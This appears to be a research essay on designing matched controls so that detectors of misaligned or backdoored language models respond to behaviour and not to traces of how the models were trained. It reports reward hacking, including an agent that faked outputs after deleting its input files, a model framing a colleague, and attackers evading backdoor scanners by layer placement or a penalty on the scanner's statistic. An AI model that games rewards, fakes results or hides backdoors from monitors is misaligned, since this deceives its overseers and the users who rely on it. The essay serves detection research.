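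After erasure, activations from the two recipes have the same average in every direction. On the data used to fit the erasure, no linear probe can predict the recipe with a lower average loss than always predicting the recipe's overall frequency. More refined versions first rescale the activations to account for correlations between features, so that erasure changes the activations as little as possible.

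The erasure guarantee covers only linear probes. If adapters double the spread of a feature without changing its average, a nonlinear classifier can still detect them. Erasure also removes anything that lies along the same direction as the recipe, including part of the effect of misalignment.

Confounding makes this worse. Take activations with just two numbers, where the adapter recipe shifts them by (4, 0) and misalignment shifts them by (3, 4), a distance of 5. In a balanced collection, the erasure removes the first number and leaves a misalignment effect of 4. In the collection with adapters in 80% of organisms and 20% of honest models, the difference between the recipe averages also contains 0.6 of the misalignment effect:

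(4, 0) + 0.6 × (3, 4) = (5.8, 2.4)

Erasing this direction reduces the misalignment effect from 5 to about 2.5 and fails to remove the recipe effect. Among honest models, those with adapters still differ from the others by about 1.5, now in the opposite direction to misalignment. The recipe averages match across the pooled models only because the leftover recipe effect cancels the leftover misalignment effect, so a check on those averages would suggest that the erasure had worked.

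Finding the direction from honest models alone solves this problem, because their recipe averages differ by (4, 0) whatever the mix of organisms. With complete confounding, no honest models have adapters, so the only available direction is (7, 4), which contains both effects. Erasing it removes any difference in averages that a linear probe could detect.

### Training a detector against a recipe predictor

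In adversarial training of this kind, the team trains two classifiers on a shared set of learned features. One predicts the label and the other, the adversary, predicts the recipe. The adversary learns to predict the recipe as well as it can, while the shared features change so as to lower

label loss − λ × recipe loss

where λ sets how much weight the team gives to hiding the recipe. (This is different from the adversarial training in TrojAI, where organisers altered the models' inputs.) Unlike linear erasure, the method can also remove nonlinear traces, provided that the adversary is good enough to find them. A weak adversary may fail while the recipe is still readable, so the team should train a new, stronger recipe classifier on the finished features as a check.

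If the label and the recipe coincide, the two classifiers have the same task. If the classifiers are also equally good, their losses are equal and the expression becomes (1 − λ) × loss. Training then favors features that reveal the recipe when λ is below 1, and features that hide the label when λ is above 1.

When confounding is partial, the adversary would penalise even a perfect detector. In the 80/20 collection, 80% of the adapter models are misaligned, compared with 20% of the others, so a perfect detector's verdicts would predict the recipe correctly 80% of the time. If the features contained no information about the recipe, the detector would have to flag the same share of models from both recipes, and at least 30% of its verdicts would be wrong. The team can avoid this by training the adversary only on honest models, so that it penalises differences between recipes and not differences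 in how many organisms each recipe produced. This assumes that the recipe leaves the same traces in honest models as in organisms.

### Fitting the correction on the training models

Every correction estimates something from data, such as an average, a set of surrogate variables, or a direction to erase. If a team fits the correction to the whole collection before splitting the models into training and test sets, the correction has already used the test models. If it also uses the labels to preserve differences associated with them, it can leak the test labels into the features.

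The problem is clearest when the team used a recipe for only one model. Suppose a feature is pure noise, but chance differences elsewhere in the collection lead the regression to estimate an average of 5.0 for honest models and 5.2 for misaligned ones. If a misaligned model with its own recipe has a reading of 7.3, the regression attributes the extra 2.1 to the recipe and subtracts it, leaving exactly 5.2. An honest model with its own recipe and a reading of 3.9 is likewise corrected to exactly 5.0. The noise feature now perfectly separates honest from misaligned models that each have their own recipe, with an AUROC of 1.0. ComBat's shrinkage would scatter the readings around these two values without removing the difference between them.

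To avoid this, the team should split the models first, fit every step of the correction on the training models, and apply it unchanged to the test models without using their labels. In cross-validation, it has to repeat the fitting for each split. The team should also use only the training models to make choices that may not look like fitting, such as which features to use as negative controls.

In a leave-one-recipe-out test, the team can't estimate the held-out recipe's shift from the training models, because none of them used that recipe. It can either leave the held-out models uncorrected or train harmless reference models with that recipe. An auditor who receives a suspect model from outside may not know its recipe, and so may have neither the recipe's average nor a reference model to correct with.

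Nygaard and colleagues used an easy check that would also work here. They kept the real groups and batches but replaced the measurements with random numbers, ran the usual correction and test, and got far too many small p-values. A team can likewise run random numbers through its whole detector pipeline, keeping the real labels and recipes. The AUROC on test models should average 0.5 over many repetitions, and a higher average means that the processing is leaking label information into the data. The check can't reveal recipe effects that were in the real features from the start, because the random numbers have replaced those features.

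## When a trace of construction is fair evidence

Matched controls and statistical corrections both try to stop a detector from using traces of the recipe. One could object that this throws away good evidence, because real misaligned models also have a training history. In full, the argument is:

1. A model becomes misaligned because of something in its training.
2. That training leaves a measurable trace.
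3. A detector that does well on model organisms recognises the trace.
4. Misaligned models in actual use carry the same trace.
5. Good models in actual use seldom carry it.
6. Therefore an alarm is evidence of misalignment, whether the detector responds to the behaviour or only to the trace.

This argument is valid, and experiments on organisms can support its first three premises. The other two are about models in use. Bayes' rule shows how much depends on them:

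odds after an alarm = odds before × (share of bad models flagged / share of good models flagged)

If a detector flags 95% of bad models and 5% of good ones, a flag makes the odds that a model is bad 19 times higher. If it flags 95% of both, a flag doesn't change those odds.

### A backdoor added by an attacker

The objection is strongest when an attacker fine-tunes a backdoor into a public model and uploads the result. The attacker has to train the model on some data, so the copy a customer downloads carries a trace much like the model organism's. According to Reese and colleagues, TrojAI focused on inspecting finished models because many organisations get their models from outside suppliers and can't see the training data.

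In *TokenScanner*, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested a detector for this situation on adapters for an image generator. People share such adapters to add a style or a character, and a backdoored one also produces the attacker's chosen image when a trigger appears in the prompt. The scanner measures how strongly the adapter responds to each token in the vocabulary, because a trigger that appears often in training tends to get an unusually strong response. It caught 96.55% of 840 backdoored adapters, and for 99.4% of them one of its top five candidates was part of the trigger. The presence of an adapter alone would not have indicated a backdoor, since Liu and Zhang cite a survey in which more than 70% of 10,000 image-generation checkpoints were based on LoRA, a type of adapter.

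Liu and Zhang also noticed that one attack used much more training data than ordinary public adapters do, which raised its scores. A rule based on the single strongest response caught every adapter made with that attack. They instead compared the top five responses with the top twenty, which is less sensitive to the amount of data, and caught 80%. The first rule probably caught the other 20% because of how much data the attack used, which another attacker could easily change.

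The scanner flagged none of the harmless adapters that Liu and Zhang trained with the same settings as the attacks. But it flagged 10.95% of 840 popular adapters from public sites, close to the 10% they had aimed for when setting the threshold. Matched controls can show what a detector responds to, but its false-alarm rate in use depends on the full range of harmless models. For example, many harmless adapters have their own activation words, and these also produced strong responses in another of Liu and Zhang's tests.

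An attacker can also try to hide the trace. Khilar tried this against the method that ranks tokens by their effect on the weights. The method still found part of the trigger in 12 of 14 models whose earliest layers the attacker had left untouched. It failed on all 16 models where the attacker had kept the backdoor out of the first 13 layers and filled those layers with plausible-looking changes. It also failed on all eight models trained with a penalty on the method's statistic, although their backdoors worked perfectly. Looking for a trace therefore works well against a careless attacker, but finding none is weak evidence that a model is clean.

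### Reward hacking learned in ordinary training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Reward hacking means getting the score without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before its tests run. This behaviour can develop without anyone deliberately training it in. *Tmax* (2026), which describes an agent that works in a computer terminal, reports two clear cases after ordinary reinforcement learning. In one, the agent accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process, created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand.

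A detector that looks for a separate fine-tuning step will find none in such a model. Reinforcement learning may also leave less of the kind of trace that supervised fine-tuning leaves. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) put random strings of tokens into documents used in reinforcement learning and tested whether the model later found them more probable. This test had an AUROC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. The detectable influence consisted of small shifts across many answers.

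A detector that responds to reinforcement learning in general would be no better, because nearly every current assistant has been through it. Even comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning may show no clear break. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that behaviours often exist before reinforcement learning starts, and that their later frequency depends on how common they already were and how much the reward favours them.

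Researchers have recently begun to make organisms this way. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack its coding tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They argue that an organism is more likely to have internal representations similar to those of the model it stands in for if the two were trained in similar ways. When the prompt described the loopholes but told the models not to use them, all four models still learned to hack under most settings.

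Wider misalignment was much less consistent. The controls had the same training with the loopholes closed. In a version where models learned about the loopholes from synthetic documents, one small OLMo model framed a colleague in 65% of trials of one test. But its overall increase in misalignment over the control was less clearly significant, because the control had also drifted slightly towards misalignment. Someone who compared it with the original model instead would have attributed that drift to hacking.

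Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Some models learned to hack and became more misaligned, while others never learned to hack and did not become more misaligned. In further runs, the training prompt said that hacking was acceptable, and those models hacked too but scored about the same for misalignment as models that never hacked. Flagging every model trained on exploitable tasks would therefore catch all three groups, and flagging every model that learned to hack would catch two, only one of which became broadly misaligned.

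Training content and behaviour are not fully separate in reinforcement learning. A model trains on its own answers, so it trains on examples of hacking only in runs where it finds a hack.

Sometimes bad examples enter the training data by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o4-mini solve number puzzles and kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the tests. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. After fine-tuning on the o4-mini solutions, a Qwen model that had not previously learned to cheat ended up cheating on 96% of problems, while Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters stayed near zero. A detector that flagged models for traces of the cheating examples would correctly flag the Qwen model but wrongly flag Llama.

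Some detectors for reward hacking are trained on models that learned it from examples rather than through rewards. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish an adapter fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking from one fine-tuned on general instructions. On new adapters, the classifier's score generally rose with the share of hacking examples in their training data. It also agreed fairly well with an AI judge that read the answers. But the scores would rise in the same way if the classifier measured only exposure to the hacking dataset. All the adapters were also trained by supervised fine-tuning, so the study didn't test the classifier on hacking learned through rewards.

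*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses a more suitable design. It follows a single run over time and probes successive checkpoints on the same fixed tasks and solutions, so a change in the score had to come from the model and not from differences in what it wrote. Later checkpoints have also trained for longer, so a team would need the same measurements from a run with the loopholes closed to separate the effect of the loopholes from that of longer training.

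### A harmless model with the same trace

If a company fine-tunes a public model to answer tax questions, the result may carry a strong trace of narrow training even though nothing is wrong with it. Benchmarks of model organisms can miss this problem. All 56 models in *AuditBench* have a hidden behaviour, so an auditor's success rate on them doesn't measure false alarms.

The maker's good intentions don't guarantee a safe model either, since fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 adapters from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They compared each fine-tuned model with its base model on 1,523 safety prompts in 13 categories, and labelled it safer, unchanged or riskier in each category. All these models have an adapter,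 so the presence of one can't show which became riskier.

Yoshida and colleagues also trained probes to predict the labels. For models in the training set, the probes were right about 65% of the time on new categories, compared with about 44% for always giving the most common answer. When the models were also new, the probes were right 45% and 47% of the time for the two base models, slightly less often than always giving the most common answer (48% and 51%). That strategy can't replace a probe, because it would never find a riskier model, but the drop in the probes' accuracy fits the researchers' suggestion that the probes benefited from regularities specific to the models they were trained on.

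### One bad model in a hundred

Suppose 1% of 10,000 models are bad. A detector catches 95% of them, and it also flags the 20% of good models that somebody fine-tuned on a narrow task.

| | Models | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Good | 9,900 | 1,980 | 7,920 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,075 | 7,925 |

Only 95 of the 2,075 flagged models (4.6%) are bad. In a test collection with equal numbers of good and bad models, 83% of the models flagged by the same detector would be bad.

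The detector is still useful for deciding which models to inspect. If a team inspects only the flagged models, it does about a fifth of the work of inspecting them all and misses five bad models. Rejecting every flagged model without inspection would discard 1,980 good models to stop 95 bad ones.

A second detector helps if it responds to something other than the trace of narrow training that the first one picked up. If it catches 95% of the remaining bad models and flags 5% of the remaining good ones, both detectors flag about 90 bad and 99 good models, so nearly half of the models flagged twice are bad. A second detector that responds to the same trace will flag the same models again, which adds very little evidence that they are bad.

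If 1% of adapters were backdoored, about 8% of the alarms from Liu and Zhang's scanner would be correct. Their stricter threshold, which flags 5.24% of public adapters and catches 84.29% of backdoored ones, would raise that share to 14%. A scanner that catches 95% of backdoored adapters would need a false-alarm rate just under 1% for half of its alarms to be correct.

To show that a false-alarm rate is that low, a study must test about 300 good models without a false alarm, and few studies test so many. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. A scanner that flags a fifth of all clean models would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time.

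### What an alarm can support

The claim that an alarm supports depends on what the detector responds to:

| The detector responds to | An alarm supports the claim that | It leaves open whether |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter rank or distance from the base model | Somebody fine-tuned the model | The fine-tuning did any harm |
| A subject or phrase from training | Training dwelt on that subject or phrase | The model misbehaves because of it |
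| Poisoned training of a known kind | The model may contain that kind of backdoor | The backdoor still works |
| Deception in a single answer | That answer is probably deceptive | The model will deceive in other situations |

An alarm about fine-tuning can be decisive evidence against a supplier's claim that a model is an unmodified copy, although comparing the files directly would be simpler and more reliable. The alarm adds nothing if the supplier already says the model is a fine-tune.

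None of these alarms alone supports the claim that a model is generally misaligned, or that somebody made it so on purpose. Haselhorst and colleagues found signs of political censorship in models developed in China. They attribute these signs only to the models' later training and rightly do not claim that anyone installed the behaviour deliberately.

### Where the comparison with genomics breaks down

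A batch effect never causes the disease under study, because the patient was already ill or healthy when the laboratory processed the sample. An ideal correction could therefore remove everything due to the batch without losing information about the disease. Training, however, produces misalignment, so removing every trace of training would remove the misalignment too. This is why the distinction between essential and incidental parts of a training recipe matters for models.

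Training content is more like smoking, which causes lung cancer in some people and leaves marks on many who never develop it. A test for those marks would help doctors decide whom to scan, but it would not show which smokers have cancer, and it would miss cancer in people who never smoked. Similarly, a detector of narrow fine-tuning does not distinguish harmful fine-tunes from harmless ones, and it misses models that learned to cheat in ordinary reinforcement learning.

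Genomics also has no attacker. Batch effects can mislead an analyst, but nobody designs them to do so. A correction that works on last year's samples therefore has a reasonable chance of working on similar samples next year. But someone who wants to sell a backdoored model can read about the detector and build the model differently.

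## A standard for matched construction

An attacker can always change how they build a backdoored model, but a research team controls how it builds its own test collection. A team that follows the nine rules proposed here could build a collection that a detector can't sort just by how the models were built. Researchers already follow most of these rules, though seldom all at once.

1. State in advance what the detector should respond to, and fix the detector and its threshold.
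2. Record every part of each model's recipe.
3. Compare the organisms with the base model, with matched controls, with organisms that failed to learn the behaviour, and with organisms that learned it by another recipe.
4. Use every recipe for both organisms and controls.
5. Assign seeds, machines and the order of training runs at random.
6. Match behaviour rates between recipes within a stated tolerance.
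7. Count models, not prompts, when making a claim about models.
8. Test on whole recipes that are new to the detector and, where possible, on another team's organisms.
9. Report how well the recipe records predict the label without the detector.

### Levels of claim

Before testing, the team chooses which of these claims it hopes to support:

| Claim | What the detector recognises | Comparison needed |
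|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Models that went through this kind of training | Organisms and their base model |
| Known recipe | Models trained to misbehave by a recipe it has seen | Organisms and matched controls from that recipe |
| New recipe | Models trained to misbehave by a recipe it has not seen | Organisms and matched controls from that recipe |
| Behaviour | The behaviour, and not just the examples that taught it | Failed organisms and their matched controls, which should score alike |

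A behaviour claim holds only for the recipes the team tested it on. None of the four claims covers models that became misaligned by accident.

Researchers have to choose their detection method before they test it, because small decisions can change a result a great deal. When researchers moved a 2025 deception probe two layers later, it missed almost every lie in the insider-trading tests at its usual threshold. A team that tries many layers and reports the best one needs new models to confirm the result. Some researchers already make such choices in advance. Khilar fixed the method for finding triggers before creating the triggers that tested it, and Hollinsworth and colleagues chose a threshold before they compared lies with honest denials.

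### The reporting rules for microarrays

The rule about records has a precedent in genomics. Microarrays are the chips that produced much of the gene-expression data described earlier. In the late 1990s, laboratories described their chips, samples and processing in whatever way they liked, and often not at all. Researchers began drafting a common list of what to report at a meeting in November 1999, and Brazma, Hingamp and colleagues (2001), in *Minimum information about a microarray experiment (MIAME)*, presented the result. It asks for enough detail that others can interpret an experiment, compare it with similar ones and repeat it. Each of its six parts has a rough counterpart for a collection of models:

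| Part of MIAME | Counterpart for models |
|---|---|
| Experimental design | The models the team planned, trained and discarded, with reasons |
| Array design | The prompts, layers and software that produce the detector's inputs |
| Samples | The base model, training examples, method, settings and seed |
| Hybridisations (washing the sample over the chip) | The machine, software version and date of each measurement |
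| Measurements | Raw and processed readings for every model |
| Normalisation controls | Any reference models and corrections |

MIAME specifies what to report but not the file format or the laboratory methods. Brazma and colleagues expected complaints about the extra work. They replied that a laboratory uses the same chips and procedures for many experiments, so it can describe them once and then report only what changed. They also allowed companies that wanted to keep the DNA sequences on their chips secret to name instead the reference sequence from which they had derived each one.

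Journals then made the rules compulsory. The society behind MIAME persuaded *Nature*, *The Lancet* and *Cell* to require it in 2002, according to *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models*, a review of laboratory tests for liver damage. Oliver (2003) announced the same policy for a smaller journal in *On the MIAME Standards and Central Repositories of Microarray Data*, but that journal exempted papers that used a microarray only to pick out a few genes for deeper study, and it was less strict about public deposit of the data. In *Submission of Microarray Data to Public Repositories*, Ball, Brazma and colleagues (2004) asked all journals to make public deposit a condition of publication. Brazma (2009) reports in *Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME)* that most scientific journals had adopted the guidelines and other fields had copied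 them.

Researchers shared their data much less often than the journals' policies would suggest. Piwowar (*Who Shares?*, 2011) searched two public databases for the data behind 11,603 microarray articles. The share with public data rose from under 5% for articles published in 2001 to between 30% and 35% for 2007–2009, or about 45% after allowing for datasets the search would have missed. An earlier count, cited in *Recall and bias of retrieving gene expression microarray datasets through PubMed identifiers*, found public data for 47% of 397 studies.

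Even published data were often hard to use. For *Repeatability of published microarray gene expression analyses*, two teams of analysts tried to reproduce one table or figure from each of 18 articles published in *Nature Genetics* in 2005 and 2006. They succeeded with two, partly succeeded with six and failed with ten. Most failures came from missing data, and most discrepancies came from incomplete descriptions of the data or the processing. In 2010, the group that found batch effects in nine public datasets still considered consistent reporting of processing dates and groups the biggest challenge.

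A rule for models should therefore depend as little as possible on people filling in forms. Training software usually reads the learning rate, batch size, seed and data files from a configuration file. A team can publish that file with every model and have the software add the code version, machine and date. In the study of European and Asian populations, the raw file headers contained the dates that revealed the confounding, while the paper's statement about randomisation was wrong.

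A person still has to record some facts, such as who or what wrote the training examples and why the team discarded certain models. Szablewski and colleagues provide a nearly complete record. They list the learning rate and number of examples for every organism in their main comparison, and they released the models, data and code. TrojAI's organisers also kept records for most rounds, which let the evaluators discover that training settings predicted a detector's accuracy.

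### Four kinds of comparison model

The base model costs nothing to include, and most studies of organisms already use it. By itself it supports only the fine-tuning claim.

A matched control has the same base model, training method, settings and prompts as its model organism, but is trained on good answers. Domingues and colleagues trained such controls for 12 of their 13 datasets. They gave each control the same random seed as its misaligned counterpart, so that neither the adapter settings nor the seed could explain a difference between the two models.

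Other teams could make controls from data that already exist. Szablewski and colleagues took their chat transcripts from preference pairs in which the chosen answer shows the behaviour and the rejected answer doesn't. Fine-tuning on the rejected answers would produce a control trained on the same prompts. This would work best for the cake organisms, because the two answers in each of those pairs differ only in one false fact. For the submarine organisms, an AI model had rewritten only the chosen answers, so the control would also differ in who wrote its examples. Paraphrasing the rejected answers with the same AI model would reduce that difference.

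A failed organism is a model that was trained on the bad examples but didn't learn the behaviour. The TrojAI evaluators showed why comparison with failed organisms is worthwhile. They ran detectors on backdoored models that had been too weak for the contest, and the question-answering detectors did almost as well as before. Teams produce such failures while tuning their settings, but the failed runs often differ from the successful ones in learning rate or amount of data.

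A team can avoid that problem by using Wang and colleagues' merging method to move a successful organism's weights back towards the base model until the behaviour fades. If the organism uses an adapter, the team only has to multiply the adapter's contribution by a number q below 1. The team would weaken the matched control by the same q.

Suppose a detector measures a trace that grows in proportion to the change in weights. At q = 0.6, the gap between organisms and controls shrinks to 60% of its former size, but so do the random differences between training runs, which leaves the AUROC about the same. If the detector responds to the behaviour instead, the AUROC should fall towards 0.5. A high AUROC is harder to interpret than a low one here, because a weakened organism may keep a disposition too faint to affect its answers.

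The last comparison is with organisms that learned the same behaviour through a different recipe. *AuditBench* used four recipes. Szablewski and colleagues used seven, and they recommend adding students distilled from DPO-trained organisms. Activation oracles identified the behaviour of these students only 6.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% for organisms made by repeating OLMo's own DPO stage. The students also took far less compute to train.

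### Crossing, random assignment and behaviour rates

If every recipe produces equal numbers of organisms and controls, knowing a model's recipe doesn't help predict its label. The simulation by Soneson and colleagues supports this. TrojAI's organisers put clean and backdoored models through the same pipeline, although their rule for admitting backdoored models may have made the numbers unequal.

Random assignment of machines and running order has the least direct support. The case for it comes from the mouse experiment, in which washing males and females separately nearly tripled the number of genes that seemed to differ by sex. A change of machine or software may have a much smaller effect on a fine-tuned model, or none that matters, but random assignment takes almost no effort.

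There is better evidence for matching behaviour rates. Szablewski and colleagues call for it as a minimum standard, and kept nearly all their organisms within six percentage points of a reference organism. They measured each rate on 435 prompts. For an organism with a rate of 30%, the standard error is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 435) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

and the difference between two such organisms has a standard error of about 3.1 points. Two organisms with identical true rates would therefore differ by up to six points in about 95% of measurements. A team that wanted to verify a tolerance of three points would need around 1,740 prompts.

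A six-point tolerance is too loose when the behaviour is rare. Two of the Italian-food organisms had rates of 9.2% and 14.5%, which are within six points of each other, but the second favoured Italian food more than one and a half times as often as the first. The team could limit the ratio between the rates as well as the difference.

Models with matched misalignment rates can also behave differently. Domingues and colleagues studied groups of fine-tuned models whose overall rates were within five percentage points of one another, and found that the models could still differ greatly when eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and discrimination, were measured separately. It therefore helps to measure several related behaviours, and to check how often the behaviour appears where it shouldn't. In the main organisms of Szablewski and colleagues, it appeared in 0.14% of answers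 to unrelated prompts on average, and never in more than 1%.

### Sample size, new recipes and the baseline from records

TrojAI's contests counted models rather than prompts from the start, because each network was one case to classify. Domingues and colleagues have 96 matched pairs of models but only one training run for each combination of model and dataset, so they can draw stronger conclusions about the average pair than about any single combination.

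Testing on new recipes guards against failures like the one in TrojAI's round 13, where a weight classifier that had done well in other rounds did no better than guessing. Hollinsworth and colleagues partly did this by testing their probes on seven organisms that another team had built.

Of the nine rules, the baseline from records seems to be the least often followed. The TrojAI evaluators did something similar when they checked which training settings predicted a detector's mistakes. In a fully crossed collection, the records should predict the label no better than chance. If they do better, the team may have discarded more organisms than controls under some recipes, or changed a setting for one group and forgotten to change it for the other.

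### A study with 80 models

Suppose a team has a detector for models that hide their instructions from users. The detector scores a model by how far its activations point in a fixed direction, averaged over a set of harmless prompts. The team found a direction for each of two base models by comparing organisms fine-tuned on chats with the untouched base model. It now freezes the detector and trains a new collection:

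2 labels × 4 recipes × 2 base models × 5 seeds = 80 models

The recipes are fine-tuning on chats, fine-tuning on synthetic documents, DPO and distillation. The detector has previously been exposed only to the first. The team trains the controls on similar examples in which the assistant is open about its instructions. For distillation, each DPO model is the teacher for a student built from the other base model, so the team needs no extra teachers. Each seed gets its own newly written examples, because five runs on one dataset would share its quirks. The team also makes a weakened copy of each model, without further training.

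The team compares organisms only with controls from the same recipe and base model. Each of the eight combinations has five organisms and five controls, giving 25 pairs for computing the AUROC. The chats have 50 pairs in total, and the three new recipes have 150. If the detector were guessing, the standard error would be about 0.14 for the chats and 0.08 for the new recipes.

Here are three invented outcomes:

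| Comparison | Fine-tuning only | One recipe | All recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms that score above their base model | 40 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Organisms and controls, chats (AUROC) | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Organisms and controls, new recipes (AUROC) | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Weakened organisms and controls, chats (AUROC) | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Weakened organisms and controls, new recipes (AUROC) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

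A study that used only the base model for comparison would have reported near-perfect detection in all three cases.

In the first outcome, the detector responds to fine-tuning but can't tell organisms from controls. The team can claim that it recognises fine-tuned models. The result for new recipes makes an AUROC above about 0.65 unlikely, but the detector could still have a slight ability to tell organisms from controls, too small to detect with 80 models.

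In the second outcome, the team can make the known-recipe claim for chats. A company that fine-tunes all its own models on chats might find such a detector useful. But the detector separates the weakened organisms from their controls as easily as it does the full-strength ones, so it may be responding to the bad chats rather than the behaviour they taught. An auditor who doesn't know how a model was made has no reason to rely on the detector.

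The third outcome supports both the new-recipe claim and the behaviour claim, for this behaviour and these base models. The score stays high on recipes the detector has never seen and falls close to chance when the behaviour disappears. If the detector had kept an AUROC of 0.90 on the weakened organisms, the outcome would support only the new-recipe claim.

Even then, the team should report the new recipes separately. An average of 0.91 could come from AUROCs of 1.00, 0.98 and 0.76, and the recipe with the lowest score might be the most like real training. The 40 controls are also too few to measure a low false-alarm rate precisely. Even if none of them triggers an alarm, the true rate could be as high as 7%.

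The collection is better suited to testing a detector than to training one. Huster and colleagues estimated that their weight classifier needs about 50 models of each architecture, and this study has 40.

### A version with 12 models

A team with less money could use one base model, one familiar recipe, one new recipe and three seeds:

2 labels × 2 recipes × 1 base model × 3 seeds = 12 models

A detector that ranked models at random would place all three organisms above all three controls one time in 20 for a given recipe, and one time in 400 for both, so perfect separation would be fairly strong evidence. But the standard error of that detector's AUROC is about 0.25 for each recipe, so a result of 0.75 would be very weak evidence.

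The smaller study provides no evidence about other base models, and its claim about new recipes rests on a single recipe. With only six controls, a detector could raise no false alarms and still have a true false-alarm rate of 39%. The team can keep the records, the random assignment and the weakened copies, since they add almost nothing to the cost. It should also keep the controls, because 12 organisms without controls would support only the fine-tuning claim.

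A team that can't train models could run its detector on the organisms that Szablewski and colleagues released. If organisms that show the same behaviour at similar rates got very different scores depending on their recipe, the team would learn that its detector is sensitive to the recipe, but not whether it can tell those organisms from harmless models.

### Five published studies

The table applies some of the rules to studies already described. From Wang and colleagues' study, it includes only the 80 retrained organisms with hidden decision rules.

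| Study | Matched controls | Recipes for the same behaviour | Behaviour rates | Separate training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huster and colleagues | Clean models from the same pipeline | Settings varied within a round | Minimum required, not matched | Over 100 models in each round |
| *AuditBench* | None | Four | Not matched between training methods | One for each behaviour and recipe |
| Szablewski and colleagues | None | Seven | Mostly within six points | Three data orders for one behaviour |
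| Wang and colleagues | None | Two | Held fixed, according to the paper | One retraining for each organism |
| Domingues and colleagues | 12 of 13 datasets | One | Measured, not matched | One for each model and dataset |

Only Huster and colleagues tested a detector against clean models built the same way. Their results support a known-recipe claim for most of the rounds, but round 13 counts against a new-recipe claim. Szablewski and colleagues varied the recipe more than anyone else but trained no controls. Domingues and colleagues trained 96 matched controls but used one set of training settings and studied behaviour, not detectors. A team could combine the two designs by training a control for each of the 61 organisms.

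Most of these studies were designed to answer other questions, so the gaps are not necessarily faults. *AuditBench* tests whether an auditor can name a hidden behaviour, which is harder than sorting models into good and bad. An auditor who correctly names a secret loyalty to Russia, for example, could not have inferred it from an adapter's rank.

### The cost of matched controls

Controls double the number of models to train, but fine-tuning small models takes little compute. Each of the unmixed cake organisms that Szablewski and colleagues made from OLMo took 3,584 training examples with chats, 2,688 with DPO or 960 with documents. At 3,584 examples each, all 80 models in the invented study would take 286,720, fewer than the 378,301 used to repeat OLMo's DPO stage for a single organism. A team that wants to include this more realistic recipe will probably have to make fewer models with it,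 or use distillation instead.

Larger models cost far more to train, although *AuditBench* built 56 organisms with 70 billion parameters each. Tuning the settings until the behaviour rates match takes further runs. Testing can be expensive too. Szablewski and colleagues called an investigator model 240 times per organism to evaluate activation oracles. The same test on 80 models would take 19,200 calls, and judges would then have to score the answers.

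If money is short, it makes sense to test fewer behaviours and keep the controls. Without controls, a study can't establish the known-recipe claim for any behaviour, even if it tests ten, whereas testing just two with controls might establish it for both.

### Models that nobody can rebuild

Outsiders can't retrain a leading company's model, and the company is unlikely to repeat all of its training to get a control, but it can repeat a late stage. For its blind audit, Anthropic made three saboteurs and two benign models from one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company could train more closely matched controls in the same way and test its detectors on them before using the detectors on the model it plans to release.

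Companies may not want to publish their training settings. The concession in MIAME suggests a compromise in which the company keeps the learning rate secret but states that the organisms and controls were trained with the same one, and an outside auditor checks this against the configuration files.

Researchers outside the company would have to test a detector on open models and assume that the result carries over. That is a large assumption, since the ranking of recipes sometimes changed even between OLMo and Gemma models of about the same size. Szablewski and colleagues also point out that many leading models lack a natural reference model, which the study's best-performing tools needed. The success of activation oracles depended heavily on the recipe when they read the difference between an Italian-food organism and its base model, but was roughly the same for every recipe when they read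 the organism alone. A team should therefore test a detector in the form an auditor would have to use.

For a model that may already be misaligned by accident, there is no model organism to match. The standard can still help an auditor judge how far to trust the detector, but the detector's result for that model remains an extrapolation.

### Factors that nobody thought to record

No list of recipe factors will be complete. MIAME's general rules mostly covered technical matters, so *MIAME/Plant* (Zimmermann, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2006) proposed additions for plant research, such as how the plants had grown and when they were harvested.

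Something similar has already happened with model organisms. After finishing their experiments, Szablewski and colleagues discovered that about 36% of a public dataset they had mixed into their training data was duplicates, so their mixed organisms had probably seen some unrelated examples repeatedly, which was unintentional. They could measure and report the problem because they had named the dataset and kept the data. Recording only the number of examples would not have revealed it.

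Random assignment helps only with unrecorded factors that vary from run to run, not with those built into the recipe or the training examples. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote or generated the preference data for these organisms, judged how often they showed their behaviour, and interpreted the output of the activation oracles. Any blind spot or recognisable style in that model could affect all three steps. Domingues and colleagues reduced one part of this risk by using two judges from different companies.
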